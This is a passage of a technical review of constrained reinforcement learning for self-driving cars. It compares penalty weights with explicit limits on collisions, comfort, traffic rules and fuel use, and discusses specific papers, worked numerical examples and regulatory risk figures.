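Lu and colleagues' fastest method without a separate inner training loop needs a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates. Their proofs cover problems with a finite number of states and, in larger problems, a simple class of policies with a linear structure, but not the deep networks in most learned driving systems.

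Engineers can also damp the swings with the *augmented Lagrangian* method, which keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method where a neural network supplies a different multiplier for each state. An overshoot in one state then spreads to similar states, which makes the instability worse. The squared penalty compensates for delays in the multiplier's updates and gives the policy a definite optimum to settle at. Experiments are needed to measure how unstable the methods are in actual training.

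### Keeping the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching by adding the multiplier to the state, alongside quantities such as position and speed. During training, the learner practises with many multipliers until it has learned the best policy for each. After deployment, the policy stays fixed, but the machine keeps updating the multiplier from its own record.

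In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for a region tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on its required time there. It grows while the robot is elsewhere. Once it is above 1 and larger than the other region's multiplier, the robot goes to the region and stays until it has caught up. The robot never follows the optimal coin-tossing policy, but in the long run it spends the required third of its time in each region.

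They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, provided that a strictly feasible policy exists and the measurements are unbiased. The average reward comes within a fixed distance of the optimum, and a smaller step size reduces that distance. In a larger simulation, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

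Running the ordinary Lagrangian method after deployment would give the same long-run averages, but the machine would have to relearn its policy at every switch. In one comparison, the policy switched about 8,000 short runs after the multiplier passed the switching point. The machine falls further behind on its requirements during such a delay.

For a car, this method has one clear advantage over choosing a driving style by coin flip. The multiplier determines the style, so an engineer can use the car's record to find out why it drove boldly on a given day. The reason would be that the car had recently been safer than required, and that may not satisfy the people it put at risk. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages, so it allows weeks in which the car is less safe than required.

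*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) applies the idea to the control of mobile phone networks, where the method must account for the overhead of switching cells on and off and for minimum times between changes.

### Charging only for the overrun

A fixed weight works much better if it applies only to the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit. Suppose the score is the trip time plus w seconds for each near-conflict per 1,000 trips beyond the fifth. At w = 12, the bold style scores 300 + 3 × 12 = 336, the middle style 335 and the cautious style 360. The middle style is now the best of the three, as it is at any weight above 11.7. If the car may mix styles, the 4/7 mixture is the single best policy at any weight above 8.57.

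A rate of 5 near-conflicts per 1,000 trips is a property of the whole policy. No single trip can exceed it, so the learner can't receive the penalty for exceeding it as an ordinary reward at each step.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by applying the budget to each trip. The method adds the cost so far to the state and applies no penalty until that total exceeds the budget. After that, the penalty is proportional to the trip's entire cost. For an electric car with limited charge, the state would include the energy already used, and the penalty would start when the car exceeded its energy allowance.

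They prove that with an infinite weight the best policy never exceeds the budget on any trip. A finite weight is enough to satisfy a chance constraint. If the probability of exceeding a budget B may be at most α, any weight of at least the following size will do:

(best return without the constraint − best return when every trip stays within budget) / (α × B)

Suppose a car can earn 10 points per trip without limits and 7 if it never brakes hard more than twice. A weight of 3 / (0.01 × 2) = 150 is enough to keep the chance of exceeding two hard brakes to 1%.

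This answers the claim that rewards can't express constraints, but it guarantees only that the policy meets the limit, not that it is the best policy that does. At a weight of 150, the car may exceed its budget far less often than 1% of the time and make less progress than the limit allows. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with a modified penalty, each weight gives the best policy for some risk level, but the designer doesn't choose which level. In their own algorithm for problems with discrete actions, the weight falls by 5% whenever all the recent training runs stay within budget, down to a set minimum.

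### When the car may not toss a coin

All the results in which a reward weight reproduces a constraint rely on randomly mixing policies, which a carmaker may not be allowed to do. Szepesvári notes that an engineer could make random choices reproducible by recording how the computer generated them, but that this wouldn't settle who is accountable for them.

Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong when the designer must choose a single solution. The problem is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where sin(x) is 0.5 and cos(x) is about 0.87.

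The weighted version minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x). For any positive c, this curve rises and then falls, so its lowest point is always at an end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) is 0 and cos(x) is 1, its worst possible value. At c = 1 the two ends tie. Even the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution, about 0.58, fails as a fixed weight, because it is below 1 and so gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit.

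The same thing happened to the middle driving style. Choosing between the two extremes by coin toss would average 0.5 on both quantities, which meets the limit and beats 0.87. Without randomization, the solution lies on a non-convex part of the trade-off curve that no weighted sum can reach. Ramirez and colleagues report that the augmented Lagrangian method found the right answer at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

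How far this applies to learned driving depends on what the network can represent. The 2019 proof of strong duality holds approximately for rich enough policy classes. But many driving policies output one preferred acceleration with some noise around it. Such a policy can't easily represent "either go now or wait", and averaging the two could make the car creep into the junction.

In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) offer a more hopeful result for problems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, in which random disturbances give every exact state zero probability. In these problems, policies that don't randomise can achieve every combination of return and cost that randomising policies can, so the duality gap is zero even without randomisation. They consider this condition mild for physical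 systems, where such disturbances are common.

The reason, though, is that the disturbances supply the randomness that the coin would have supplied. A car could drive boldly whenever the last digits of its starting position fell in the lower 4/7 of their range, and cautiously otherwise. This policy is formally deterministic, but it would be no easier to defend in court than a coin toss. Rozada and colleagues' result removes the mathematical obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee a policy that a carmaker could explain.

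Another option is to train a policy with random actions and switch the randomness off before deployment, as *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes. This is reasonable when the randomness is a small disturbance around one intended action, but it fails when the policy needs the randomness to meet the limit. If the 57% bold policy always used its most likely style, the car would drive boldly on every trip and have 8 near-conflicts per 1,000.

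### What this means in practice

A weight reproduces a limit exactly when it has a single best policy and that policy just meets the limit. This is common when the trade-off is smooth and each further gain in safety requires giving up more performance than the last. Suppose a car can follow at any distance, and its best trip time at c near-conflicts per 1,000 trips is 280 + 100/c seconds. A weight of 4 then selects only c = 5, and a weight of 25 reproduces a limit of 2. A weight also works when the best policy within the limit is at a corner of the attainable set, like the ordinary policy at the junction. If the fastest policy already meets the limit, a weight of zero is enough.

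No fixed weight on the cost is enough to reproduce the constraint when the best policy has to randomise or lies in a non-convex part of the trade-off curve between reward and cost. The practical loss may be small. Ono and colleagues generated 200 path-planning problems with random obstacles, and randomising helped in only 37 of them, often marginally. These were all one simple kind of problem with a single limit on risk, so we can't infer from them how often the loss matters in traffic.

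If a car may not randomise, the time lost to the gap depends on the training method as well as the formulation. In the three-styles example, a designer who tunes a weight until the car meets the limit ends up with the cautious style, which takes 360 seconds a trip, although the middle style would meet the limit in 335. Writing the limit as a constraint doesn't help if the car is then trained with the ordinary Lagrangian method, because every round of that method minimises a weighted sum. An engineer could measure the policy from every round and choose the fastest one within the limit, but none of them would be the middle style.

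## Whether a weight or a limit is easier to understand and set

Even when some penalty weight would produce the behaviour a designer wants, the designer still has to find that weight and understand what it means. Advocates of constraints say this is harder than choosing a limit. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) partly agree, calling a hand-picked collision penalty "often difficult to interpret".

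But *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to convert a penalty into a collision rate and applies it to other researchers' published rewards.

### Turning a penalty into a collision rate

They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, usually with help from the teams that had written them. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three imaginary trips. In one trip the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it never moves. (In the tenth paper's task, the car apparently couldn't collide with anything.)

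A sensible person would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher, although one of the seven was for a racing video game. The reward for progress is usually so large that the crash penalty has little effect on the total. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre and, by Knox and colleagues' account, deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. Driving half a kilometre and wrecking the car scores 501 points, compared with zero for staying parked.

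The crash scores lower than staying put under the other two rewards, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash has to be before staying put scores higher than driving. The continuity axiom guarantees that this threshold exists. One of the two rewards, from a 2018 project on crossing junctions, deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gives 1 point for getting across.

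| Trip | Points for time | Other points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across in 4 seconds | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until the 20-second time limit | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If p is the probability of getting across, going and waiting have the same expected return when:

p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) = −1

This gives p = 0.835. Going therefore scores higher than waiting unless the car would crash on more than about one attempt in six. At that crash rate, the car completes 5.06 crossings per crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. With a path of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The second reward, from a project on driving through crowds, gives one collision every 1.02 kilometres.

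For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Sober 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most often, travel roughly 75,000 kilometres per collision. Knox and colleagues multiplied that group's collision rate by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%, which gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. Even under the stricter of the two rewards, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

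The comparison is rough, because the human figures cover all kinds of road while the junction reward applies to 20 metres of the most dangerous kind, and because drivers don't report every bump to the police. But these differences would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 2,000.

### What the test says about weights

The rewards do very badly on this test, but the test is good evidence against the claim that nobody can interpret a weight. A designer can also run it backwards to set a penalty, which takes a few minutes and no training runs. At the junction, getting across is worth 1.8 points more than waiting. For going and waiting to score equally at N successful crossings per crash, the collision penalty must be 1.8 × N + 0.9. Requiring 2,000 kilometres per collision, about what the drunk teenager achieves, means setting N to 100,000, so the penalty must be about 180,000 points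 instead of 10.

But the number also depends on parts of the task that have nothing to do with safety. In the same project, cars had up to 60 seconds at junctions where something blocked the view. If everything else in the example stays the same, including the 10-point collision penalty, waiting for 60 seconds loses 3 points instead of 1, and going scores higher than waiting as long as fewer than about 35% of attempts end in a crash.

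The test also measures the collision rate at which driving stops outscoring staying parked, which can differ from the trained car's actual collision rate. In the made-up junction example with four policies, the patient policy earns 6 points per crossing. At a weight of 10,000, its break-even rate is 6 collisions in 10,000 crossings, but its actual rate is 1 in 10,000. The break-even rate is useful for spotting an absurd reward, but much less useful for predicting how many people a car trained on a sensible reward will hurt.

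Outsiders can run the test only if they know the whole task, and only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the researchers. A constraint has the same problem if its owner doesn't publish how they measure the quantity it limits, but a reader needs fewer facts to understand "one collision per 100,000 kilometres".

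One objection to the test is that researchers had a good reason to choose small penalties. An untrained learner crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive, and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving gets better. The penalty then changes during training, a little like a Lagrange multiplier, except that the designer chooses its final value in advance.

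Knox and colleagues also suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every term in money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths, so that the designer can add the terms together. But many terms have no obvious price. The penalties for breaking traffic laws, for example, include fines, hours lost in court and sometimes prison. Even progress is hard to price. A car that always stops halfway earns the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and refuses to start the others, but they would much rather use the second.

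### How much work it takes to find the number

In practice, researchers seldom derive their weights from anything. All eight of the teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues worry that weights found this way suit only one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads, and may lead to quite different driving elsewhere.

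Ramirez and colleagues give an example of how many training runs it can take to find a suitable penalty. They wanted to train an image classifier while removing at least half of its connections (50% sparsity). They started with one penalty that left 25% of the connections and another that left 85%, then repeatedly tried a value in between. After five more runs, they found a penalty that removed enough connections without hurting performance more than necessary. A constrained method reached the target in one run.

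The constraint made the single run only slightly slower than an ordinary one. It added 1.6% to the median time in a test of sparse training and 5.2% in a second task, which required 70% of a classifier's answers to fall in one category.

The constrained method still requires choosing a step size for the multiplier. In the second task, a wide range of step sizes gave satisfactory results, while only a narrow range of penalty weights did. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the two settings also differ in kind, because a bad weight changes which problem the learner solves, while a bad step size affects only how well it solves the intended one.

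Both tasks are classification rather than control. A program can count a network's missing connections exactly, so the multiplier is always adjusted using the true value. A driving policy's collision rate has to be estimated from trips, and old trips become out of date as the policy changes during training. If collisions are rare, noise may drive the multiplier's changes for most of training. The same noise affects the search for a fixed weight, so constraints may well keep their advantage, but these experiments don't justify expecting them to reduce five runs to one in control.

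The search gets harder with several penalties. Halving the interval works when there is one weight and raising it always increases sparsity. With three weights, changing one can alter the effect of the others. Trying every combination of five values for each would take 125 runs.

There is also some evidence from control. *CRLLK*, by Gao, Singh and colleagues, applies constrained learning to keeping a car in its lane, a task that normally requires engineers to tune the weights separately for each scenario. The method learns the weights along with the policy. The paper reports that it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on a real vehicle.

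### When the traffic changes

A weight that took weeks to tune may stop working when other drivers behave differently. Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, using a simulated car that has to merge into traffic. They varied how likely other drivers were to cooperate and how they did so. A reward engineered for one kind of traffic didn't necessarily produce the best behaviour on the same road when the traffic changed. Constrained methods with a simple reward and cost kept the car safe and efficient without retuning the reward.

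A made-up example shows why this can happen. Suppose a merging car can either push into a small gap or wait for a large one. Pushing in saves 10 seconds but causes 2 near-conflicts per 1,000 merges among cooperative drivers and 9 among uncooperative ones. Waiting causes none. If the designer subtracts 1 second from the score for each near-conflict per 1,000 merges, pushing in beats waiting by 8 seconds with cooperative drivers and by 1 second with uncooperative ones. The car therefore pushes in either way, and near-conflicts rise from 2 to 9 per 1,000 merges when drivers become less cooperative.

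With a limit of 5 instead, a car trained among the uncooperative drivers can push in on at most five merges in nine. This keeps its harm within the limit but reduces the average time saved to 5.6 seconds. A fixed weight therefore keeps the value of avoiding a near-conflict constant and lets the number of near-conflicts vary, while a fixed limit does the reverse. If the designer chose the weight because avoiding a near-conflict really is worth 1 second, then 9 near-conflicts is the right number in the worse traffic. Kamran and colleagues' result is a problem for designers who picked a weight because it happened to give an acceptable collision rate, as most seem to do.

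With a limit, the designer doesn't have to search for a new weight, but somebody still has to retrain the car or make sure that its original training covered both kinds of traffic. A car trained only among cooperative drivers would learn to push in every time, since 2 is well below 5, and would then break the limit among uncooperative ones.

Kamran (2024) argues in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty* that penalties for risky situations usually lead to either occasional failures or excessive caution, and that even policies trained with many kinds of human behaviour don't cope reliably with new driving styles. Kamran therefore adds a safety check after the learned policy. At each step, the check blocks any action that would leave the car without an emergency manoeuvre under worst-case assumptions. It needs no estimate of how often drivers cooperate.

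Limits can also be too rigid. *Brain-SAD* (2026) argues that existing constraints don't adapt to different interactions on the road, whether they cap a total over the trip or rule out individual actions. It proposes a constraint that changes with the situation. A car may well drive better under such a constraint, but it loses some of the appeal of a limit, because an inspector can no longer check the car against one fixed number.

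### Where a limit comes from

A limit such as "no more than 4 collisions in 10,000 crossings" is easy to understand, but somebody has to choose the number, and researchers often choose limits as casually as they choose weights. Lian and colleagues' limits at the CARLA junction allow a collision with the cyclist in one trip in 500. Even if each trip were a kilometre long, that would be one such collision every 500 kilometres, four times as often as the drunk teenager has a collision of any kind. Their scenario is deliberately dangerous, so this isn't a forecast for ordinary roads, but nobody would accept that limit in a real car.

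*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) bases the limit partly on the user's attitude to risk. This makes sense when only the user is at risk, but on a busy slip road other drivers share the danger, and an impatient passenger shouldn't be able to raise the limit for them.

Human driving is a more defensible starting point. Knox and colleagues note that American law forbids drunk driving but lets sober 16-year-olds drive, so the risk that society accepts presumably lies between the two, at one collision every 2,000 to 75,000 kilometres or so. That range is wide, and the public may want machines to be safer than teenage drivers.

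Regulators could settle the matter. *Towards common ethical and safe ‘behaviour’ standards for automated vehicles* (2022) warned that generally accepted standards for safe driving by machines were still missing and urgently needed. That year, the European Union adopted Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. It gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, for putting such vehicles on the market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport.

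The EU figure is ten times stricter than the one death per million hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave for human driving, and a hundred times looser than the level they thought the public would want. A disagreement of that size is at least visible, which it might not be if the figures were penalty weights.

A limit still implies a trade-off without stating it. In the example with three driving styles, the trade-off was over two hours of extra travel for each near-conflict avoided. Someone who is better at judging such trade-offs than at judging rates of near-conflicts may find the weight easier to set.

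### Whether the cost stands for harm

Designers who limit close following instead of collisions usually measure it by *time headway*, the time a car would take to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that a short headway isn't necessarily dangerous. They favour *time-to-collision*, the time until the two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed, because a small value means the car must respond immediately.

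A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 16 metres behind another at the same speed, has a headway of only 0.8 seconds. Because the gap isn't shrinking, the time-to-collision is infinite, and a limit on that measure would let the car follow this closely indefinitely. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with the braking values used earlier, the car should be 43 metres back in case the driver in front brakes hard. Headway therefore detects a risk that time-to-collision misses, even if it also raises false alarms.

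Official statistics have similar problems. California requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, in which the system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that taking over early may reduce the miles per disengagement but increase the miles per collision. A company could meet a strict limit on disengagements by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over.

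Even a count of actual collisions treats a scrape at walking pace like hitting a pedestrian at speed, a flaw Abouelazm and colleagues point out in simple collision penalties. One alternative they discuss is a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed at impact. A designer can use the same formula as a cost under a limit, but a limit of 0.02 squared-speed units per trip would mean nothing to most people and is hardly clearer than a penalty weight.

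A bad measure is just as bad in a reward as in a constraint, but a limit can be mistaken for a safety standard. A report that a car kept its headway above 1 second 99% of the time sounds reassuring, and people may forget to ask how many injuries that prevents.

### Checking a very small rate

A limit on deaths avoids the problem of proxies, but it is very slow to check. Suppose a vehicle's true rate is exactly the EU's indicative figure, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate. The probability that a fleet drives for T hours without one is then:

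e^(−T / 10,000,000)

If the death rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of seeing no deaths would fall to 5% after about 30 million hours. Engineers therefore need 30 million hours without a death before they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. Without other evidence, they need just as many hours even if the fleet has had no collisions of any kind. At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, that is 1.5 billion kilometres, which a thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take about eight years to cover.

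One death doesn't prove that the vehicle is too dangerous, but it raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Even a vehicle whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of getting through the first 30 million hours without a death, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

Using a weight instead doesn't help, because it takes the same millions of hours to find out how many deaths occur with a penalty of 180,000 points.

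A limit on a more common event is much quicker to check. If the limit is one hard-braking emergency per 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours of driving without one are enough, and a thousand cars can drive those in three days. Engineers can check a minimum following distance even faster, from the vehicles' recorded positions. But they need data on fatal crashes to link either result to deaths.

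## Adding comfort, traffic rules and fuel use as further constraints

A car that never hits anything can still make its passengers sick, cross solid lines and waste fuel. To deal with these problems as constraints, the designer gives each one its own cost and limit:

maximise over π: R(π), subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, ..., C_K(π) ≤ d_K

For K requirements, the Lagrangian method adjusts a separate multiplier for each and trains the policy on R(π) − λ₁ × C₁(π) − ... − λ_K × C_K(π).

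Suppose a designer allows 2 hard brakes, 1 second of speeding and 7 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, and the current policy averages 3 hard brakes, 0.4 seconds and 6.5 litres. The multiplier on hard braking then rises and the other two fall. If speeding and fuel use stay below their limits, their multipliers reach zero and no longer affect training. The designer can use the final multipliers to see which limits restrict the car and how much task reward it would gain from loosening each one slightly.

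The units still matter when the multipliers are updated. The usual update changes each multiplier in proportion to the excess, so with a shared step size, half a litre too much fuel changes its multiplier by the same amount as half a second too much speeding. The designer therefore has to choose a step size for each constraint or put the excesses on a common scale.

### Comfort

Passengers notice both acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source self-driving software, lists the limits for a comfort test in the NAVSIM score. Acceleration along the road must stay between −4.05 and +2.40 metres per second squared, and sideways acceleration must not exceed 4.89. Jerk must not exceed 4.13 metres per second cubed along the road, or 8.37 overall. The test covers the last 1.5 seconds of motion and the next 4 seconds of the plan.

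A car that goes from coasting to braking at 4 metres per second squared in half a second has a jerk of 8 metres per second cubed along the road, which exceeds the limit. Taking a full second reduces the jerk to 4, which is within the limit. These limits apply to the worst moment, so a ride with constant small jolts also passes. To account for the whole ride, a designer could limit the average jerk per trip, or count events such as hard brakes and lane changes.

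A comfort limit that applies at every step would be dangerous. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared, but at least 49 metres if braking is limited to 4.05. Abouelazm and colleagues found two driving rewards that penalise hard braking and warn that such penalties may conflict with safety. A limit on the average number of hard brakes leaves emergency braking available, but its multiplier still makes the learner slightly less likely to brake hard.

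It is also unclear where a comfort limit should come from. Abouelazm and colleagues found no comfort standard suited to driving rewards. The prevailing industry standard covers vibrations that reach a passenger's spine, and depends on the length of exposure and the passenger's age and height. These values are hard to set for a robotaxi, because its passengers change throughout the day and it sometimes has none.

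Limits can also be learned from recorded human driving. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits a model to drone recordings of traffic. The model scores movements that are unusual for human drivers higher than typical ones, and the planner must keep the score at or below 0.05. The planner always met this limit in the paper's tests. This is good evidence that it can follow the learned limit, but weaker evidence that passengers would find the ride comfortable, since human drivers also tailgate and brake late.

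Comfort is mostly a preference. On a bus with standing passengers, however, hard braking can injure people, so limiting it in ordinary traffic is a safety requirement.

### Traffic rules

Traffic law already sets many limits, such as a maximum speed of 50 km/h, but the designer still has to choose how to measure a violation. Suppose one car drives 1 km/h over the speed limit for 60 seconds and another drives 30 km/h over it for 2 seconds. Counting violations gives one for each car. By duration, the slower car's violation is 30 times worse. Multiplying the excess speed by the duration gives 60 for both. Squaring the excess speed before multiplying gives 60 for the slower car and 1,800 for the faster one. Of these four measures, only the last ranks the faster car as worse.

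The horizon over which a traffic constraint applies depends on the rule. A ban on driving through red lights applies at every moment, while a limit on total seconds of speeding has to be defined over a trip or a distance. Abouelazm and colleagues found that none of the driving rewards they reviewed strictly enforced speed limits. The rewards that covered speeding penalised it according to how far the car exceeded the limit.

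*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* limits how often a driving model breaks a rule. It requires 99% of the planned trajectories to avoid causing a collision, 99% to stay on the drivable area and 99% to go in the right direction. These targets are far looser than the law, since they let one plan in a hundred leave the road. Comfort and progress stay in the reward. The trained model missed all three targets. On difficult real scenes, 95.7% of its trajectories avoided causing a collision, 92.8% stayed on the drivable area and 98.9% went in the right direction. On synthetic scenes that required it to correct its course, the figures were 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%.

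Traffic rules are requirements with exceptions. *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, under which a driver must not normally cross double white lines when the nearer one is solid. If the road is clear, the driver may cross them if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 miles per hour or less.

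A designer can write the exception into the cost function, so that crossing the line counts as a violation unless these conditions hold. This makes a simple rule much harder to check. A van that is unloading and a van waiting at a red light are both stationary, but only the unloading van makes crossing necessary. The car also has to distinguish a cyclist travelling at 10 miles per hour from one travelling at 12.

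Allowing one line crossing per 100 trips would be easier, but it is a poor substitute for the exception. The learner would cross the line wherever doing so gains the most progress, perhaps to overtake a slow lorry, and might then wait behind the unloading van. A rulebook avoids this by ranking lane keeping below the rule against getting stuck, so the car crosses the line only when it has to.

### Fuel and energy

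Engineers measure energy use in litres or kilowatt-hours, usually per kilometre. The natural horizon for a limit is a trip or a full tank rather than a single step, because a car uses far more energy pulling away than cruising.

Using less fuel is always better, and there is no natural limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable fuel use. A limit of 6 litres per 100 kilometres might be easy to meet on a flat road and impossible on a mountain pass. Where the limit is easy to meet, the constrained objective does not reward using even less fuel.

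Fuel has a price, so it suits a weighted sum. If a litre costs 1.80 euros and the passenger values an hour at 15 euros, a litre is worth 7.2 minutes. Driving more slowly to save half a litre is then worthwhile if it adds less than 3.6 minutes to the trip. The designer may also add the cost of pollution, which raises the weight on fuel but doesn't create a limit on its use.

A limit on energy use makes sense when the supply is fixed. If an electric car has 12 kilowatt-hours left and the next charger is 60 kilometres away, it can use at most 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. This limit has to hold on every trip, because a car that uses 10 kilowatt-hours on half of its trips and 14 on the other half averages 12 but runs out of charge half the time. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* includes a small example in which an agent crosses a grid on a battery that drains at every step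 and has to stop to recharge. The battery may fall below 10% no more than 1% of the time.

Abouelazm and colleagues found that the driving rewards they reviewed consistently ignored economic factors such as fuel efficiency. Geng and colleagues offer energy as an objective, but they measure it as the sum of the car's squared accelerations. By that measure, a car at a steady 130 km/h uses no energy, even though air resistance makes it use more than it would at 90 km/h.

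### Deep Constrained Q-learning

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Multi Time-scale Constraints in Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, an earlier version of the Deep Constrained Q-learning paper, combine constraints on safety, traffic rules and comfort in one motorway driver. They start from Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and then acting as well as possible. The estimate is called a Q-value. After each observed step, ordinary Q-learning makes this update:

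Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The maximum covers every action a′ that the car could take next, but Kalweit and colleagues restrict it to the actions that the constraints allow in s′, so they need no penalty weight. When driving, the car takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

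A simpler method, called safe policy extraction, trains the car without constraints and blocks forbidden actions only while it drives. A toy problem shows the difference. One path leads to 2 points but passes through an unsafe state, and the safety check looks only two steps ahead. A learner trained without constraints heads for the 2 points until the check blocks the path, and by then the only way out leads to 0.5 points. With the restricted update, the learner excludes the 2 points, so it values this branch at only 0.5 from the beginning and takes another branch worth 1.

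The same thing could happen on a road. A car trained without traffic rules might move up behind a lorry, planning to overtake across a solid line. If a filter then blocks the overtaking, the car is stuck behind the lorry. A car trained with the rule would have accounted for it and could have taken another route.

In the motorway experiments, the reward measured how close the car was to its desired speed. A separate controller handled acceleration and following distance, while the learner chose every two seconds whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right. It had three constraints:

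- *Safety*: no lane change that the simulator's safety module judges unsafe, and no driving off the outermost lanes.
- *Keeping right*: move right if, at the desired speed, the car would take at least 10 seconds to reach the next vehicle in both its own lane and the lane to the right. A similar rule forbids unnecessary moves to the left. Kalweit and colleagues give the German rule as 20 seconds, so their version requires the car to move right more often.
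- *Comfort*: no more than two expected lane changes in the next 10 seconds.

To check the comfort limit, the network learns to predict the number of lane changes over each horizon from one to five steps. Each prediction adds any current lane change to the prediction for the remaining steps.

These rules can conflict, for example when the keep-right rule requires a lane change that the safety module blocks. Safety then takes priority, and the car always has a safe action because staying in the lane always counts as safe in this set-up.

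Kalweit and colleagues compared their method with safe policy extraction, with penalties in the reward, and with penalties in the network's training loss, which they call a Lagrangian method. They tried 50 random weight settings for each kind of penalty. Some settings produced fast cars that broke many rules, and others slow cars that broke few. Among the settings where the car still changed lanes, they picked the one with the fewest violations.

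They then trained each method ten times and tested it in simulated traffic with 20 to 80 vehicles. The car with safe policy extraction never changed lanes. The constrained learner drove fast, varied least between training runs and was the only one to satisfy its constraints at every step. However, it had to rely on predicted lane changes, so the actual number exceeded the comfort limit in 3.1% of decisions on average, ranging from 1.8% with 80 vehicles to 4.3% with 40.

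The comparison is less informative about safety because all the methods had the safety check switched on while driving. None made an unsafe lane change, and they differed only in speed, comfort and keeping right. The "Lagrangian" competitor used fixed weights instead of multipliers that adjust until the limits hold. The results are good evidence for putting known rules into the learning update, but they don't show that the method beats the multiplier methods used for most CMDPs.

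Kalweit and colleagues also used the method to train a driving policy on about 20,000 steps, including some 5,000 lane changes, from 147 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. In simulation, this policy did as well as the one trained in the simulator when there were 20 to 40 vehicles, but the two differed more with 50 or more.

### Many requirements at once

Removing forbidden actions works well when there are three possible manoeuvres and a program can check the rules. When control is more continuous and there are many requirements, researchers usually return to multipliers. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how well multipliers work for video game characters at the games company Ubisoft.

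The first experiment measured how quickly the search for fixed weights becomes harder as requirements are added. An agent had to cross an arena to a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each penalty weight was set to one of seven values, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights met the limit and many also performed well. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations met both limits and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations met the limits and performed well.

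A finer search might have found weights that work, since good ones can lie between the seven values tested. But 343 training runs without a success are strong evidence that designers can't rely on trial and error to set the weights for several requirements.

Their alternative uses costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Each limit is then the share of time a behaviour may occur, which a designer can choose without first training a policy to see what values are typical. All the costs also have the same scale. But these costs ignore severity, so driving 1 km/h over the speed limit would count the same as driving 30 km/h over it.

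The agent learned to meet each of five requirements when given one at a time. When given all five, it met every limit but failed completely to reach the goal. A parked car can likewise meet limits on speed, ride comfort and fuel use without reaching its destination.

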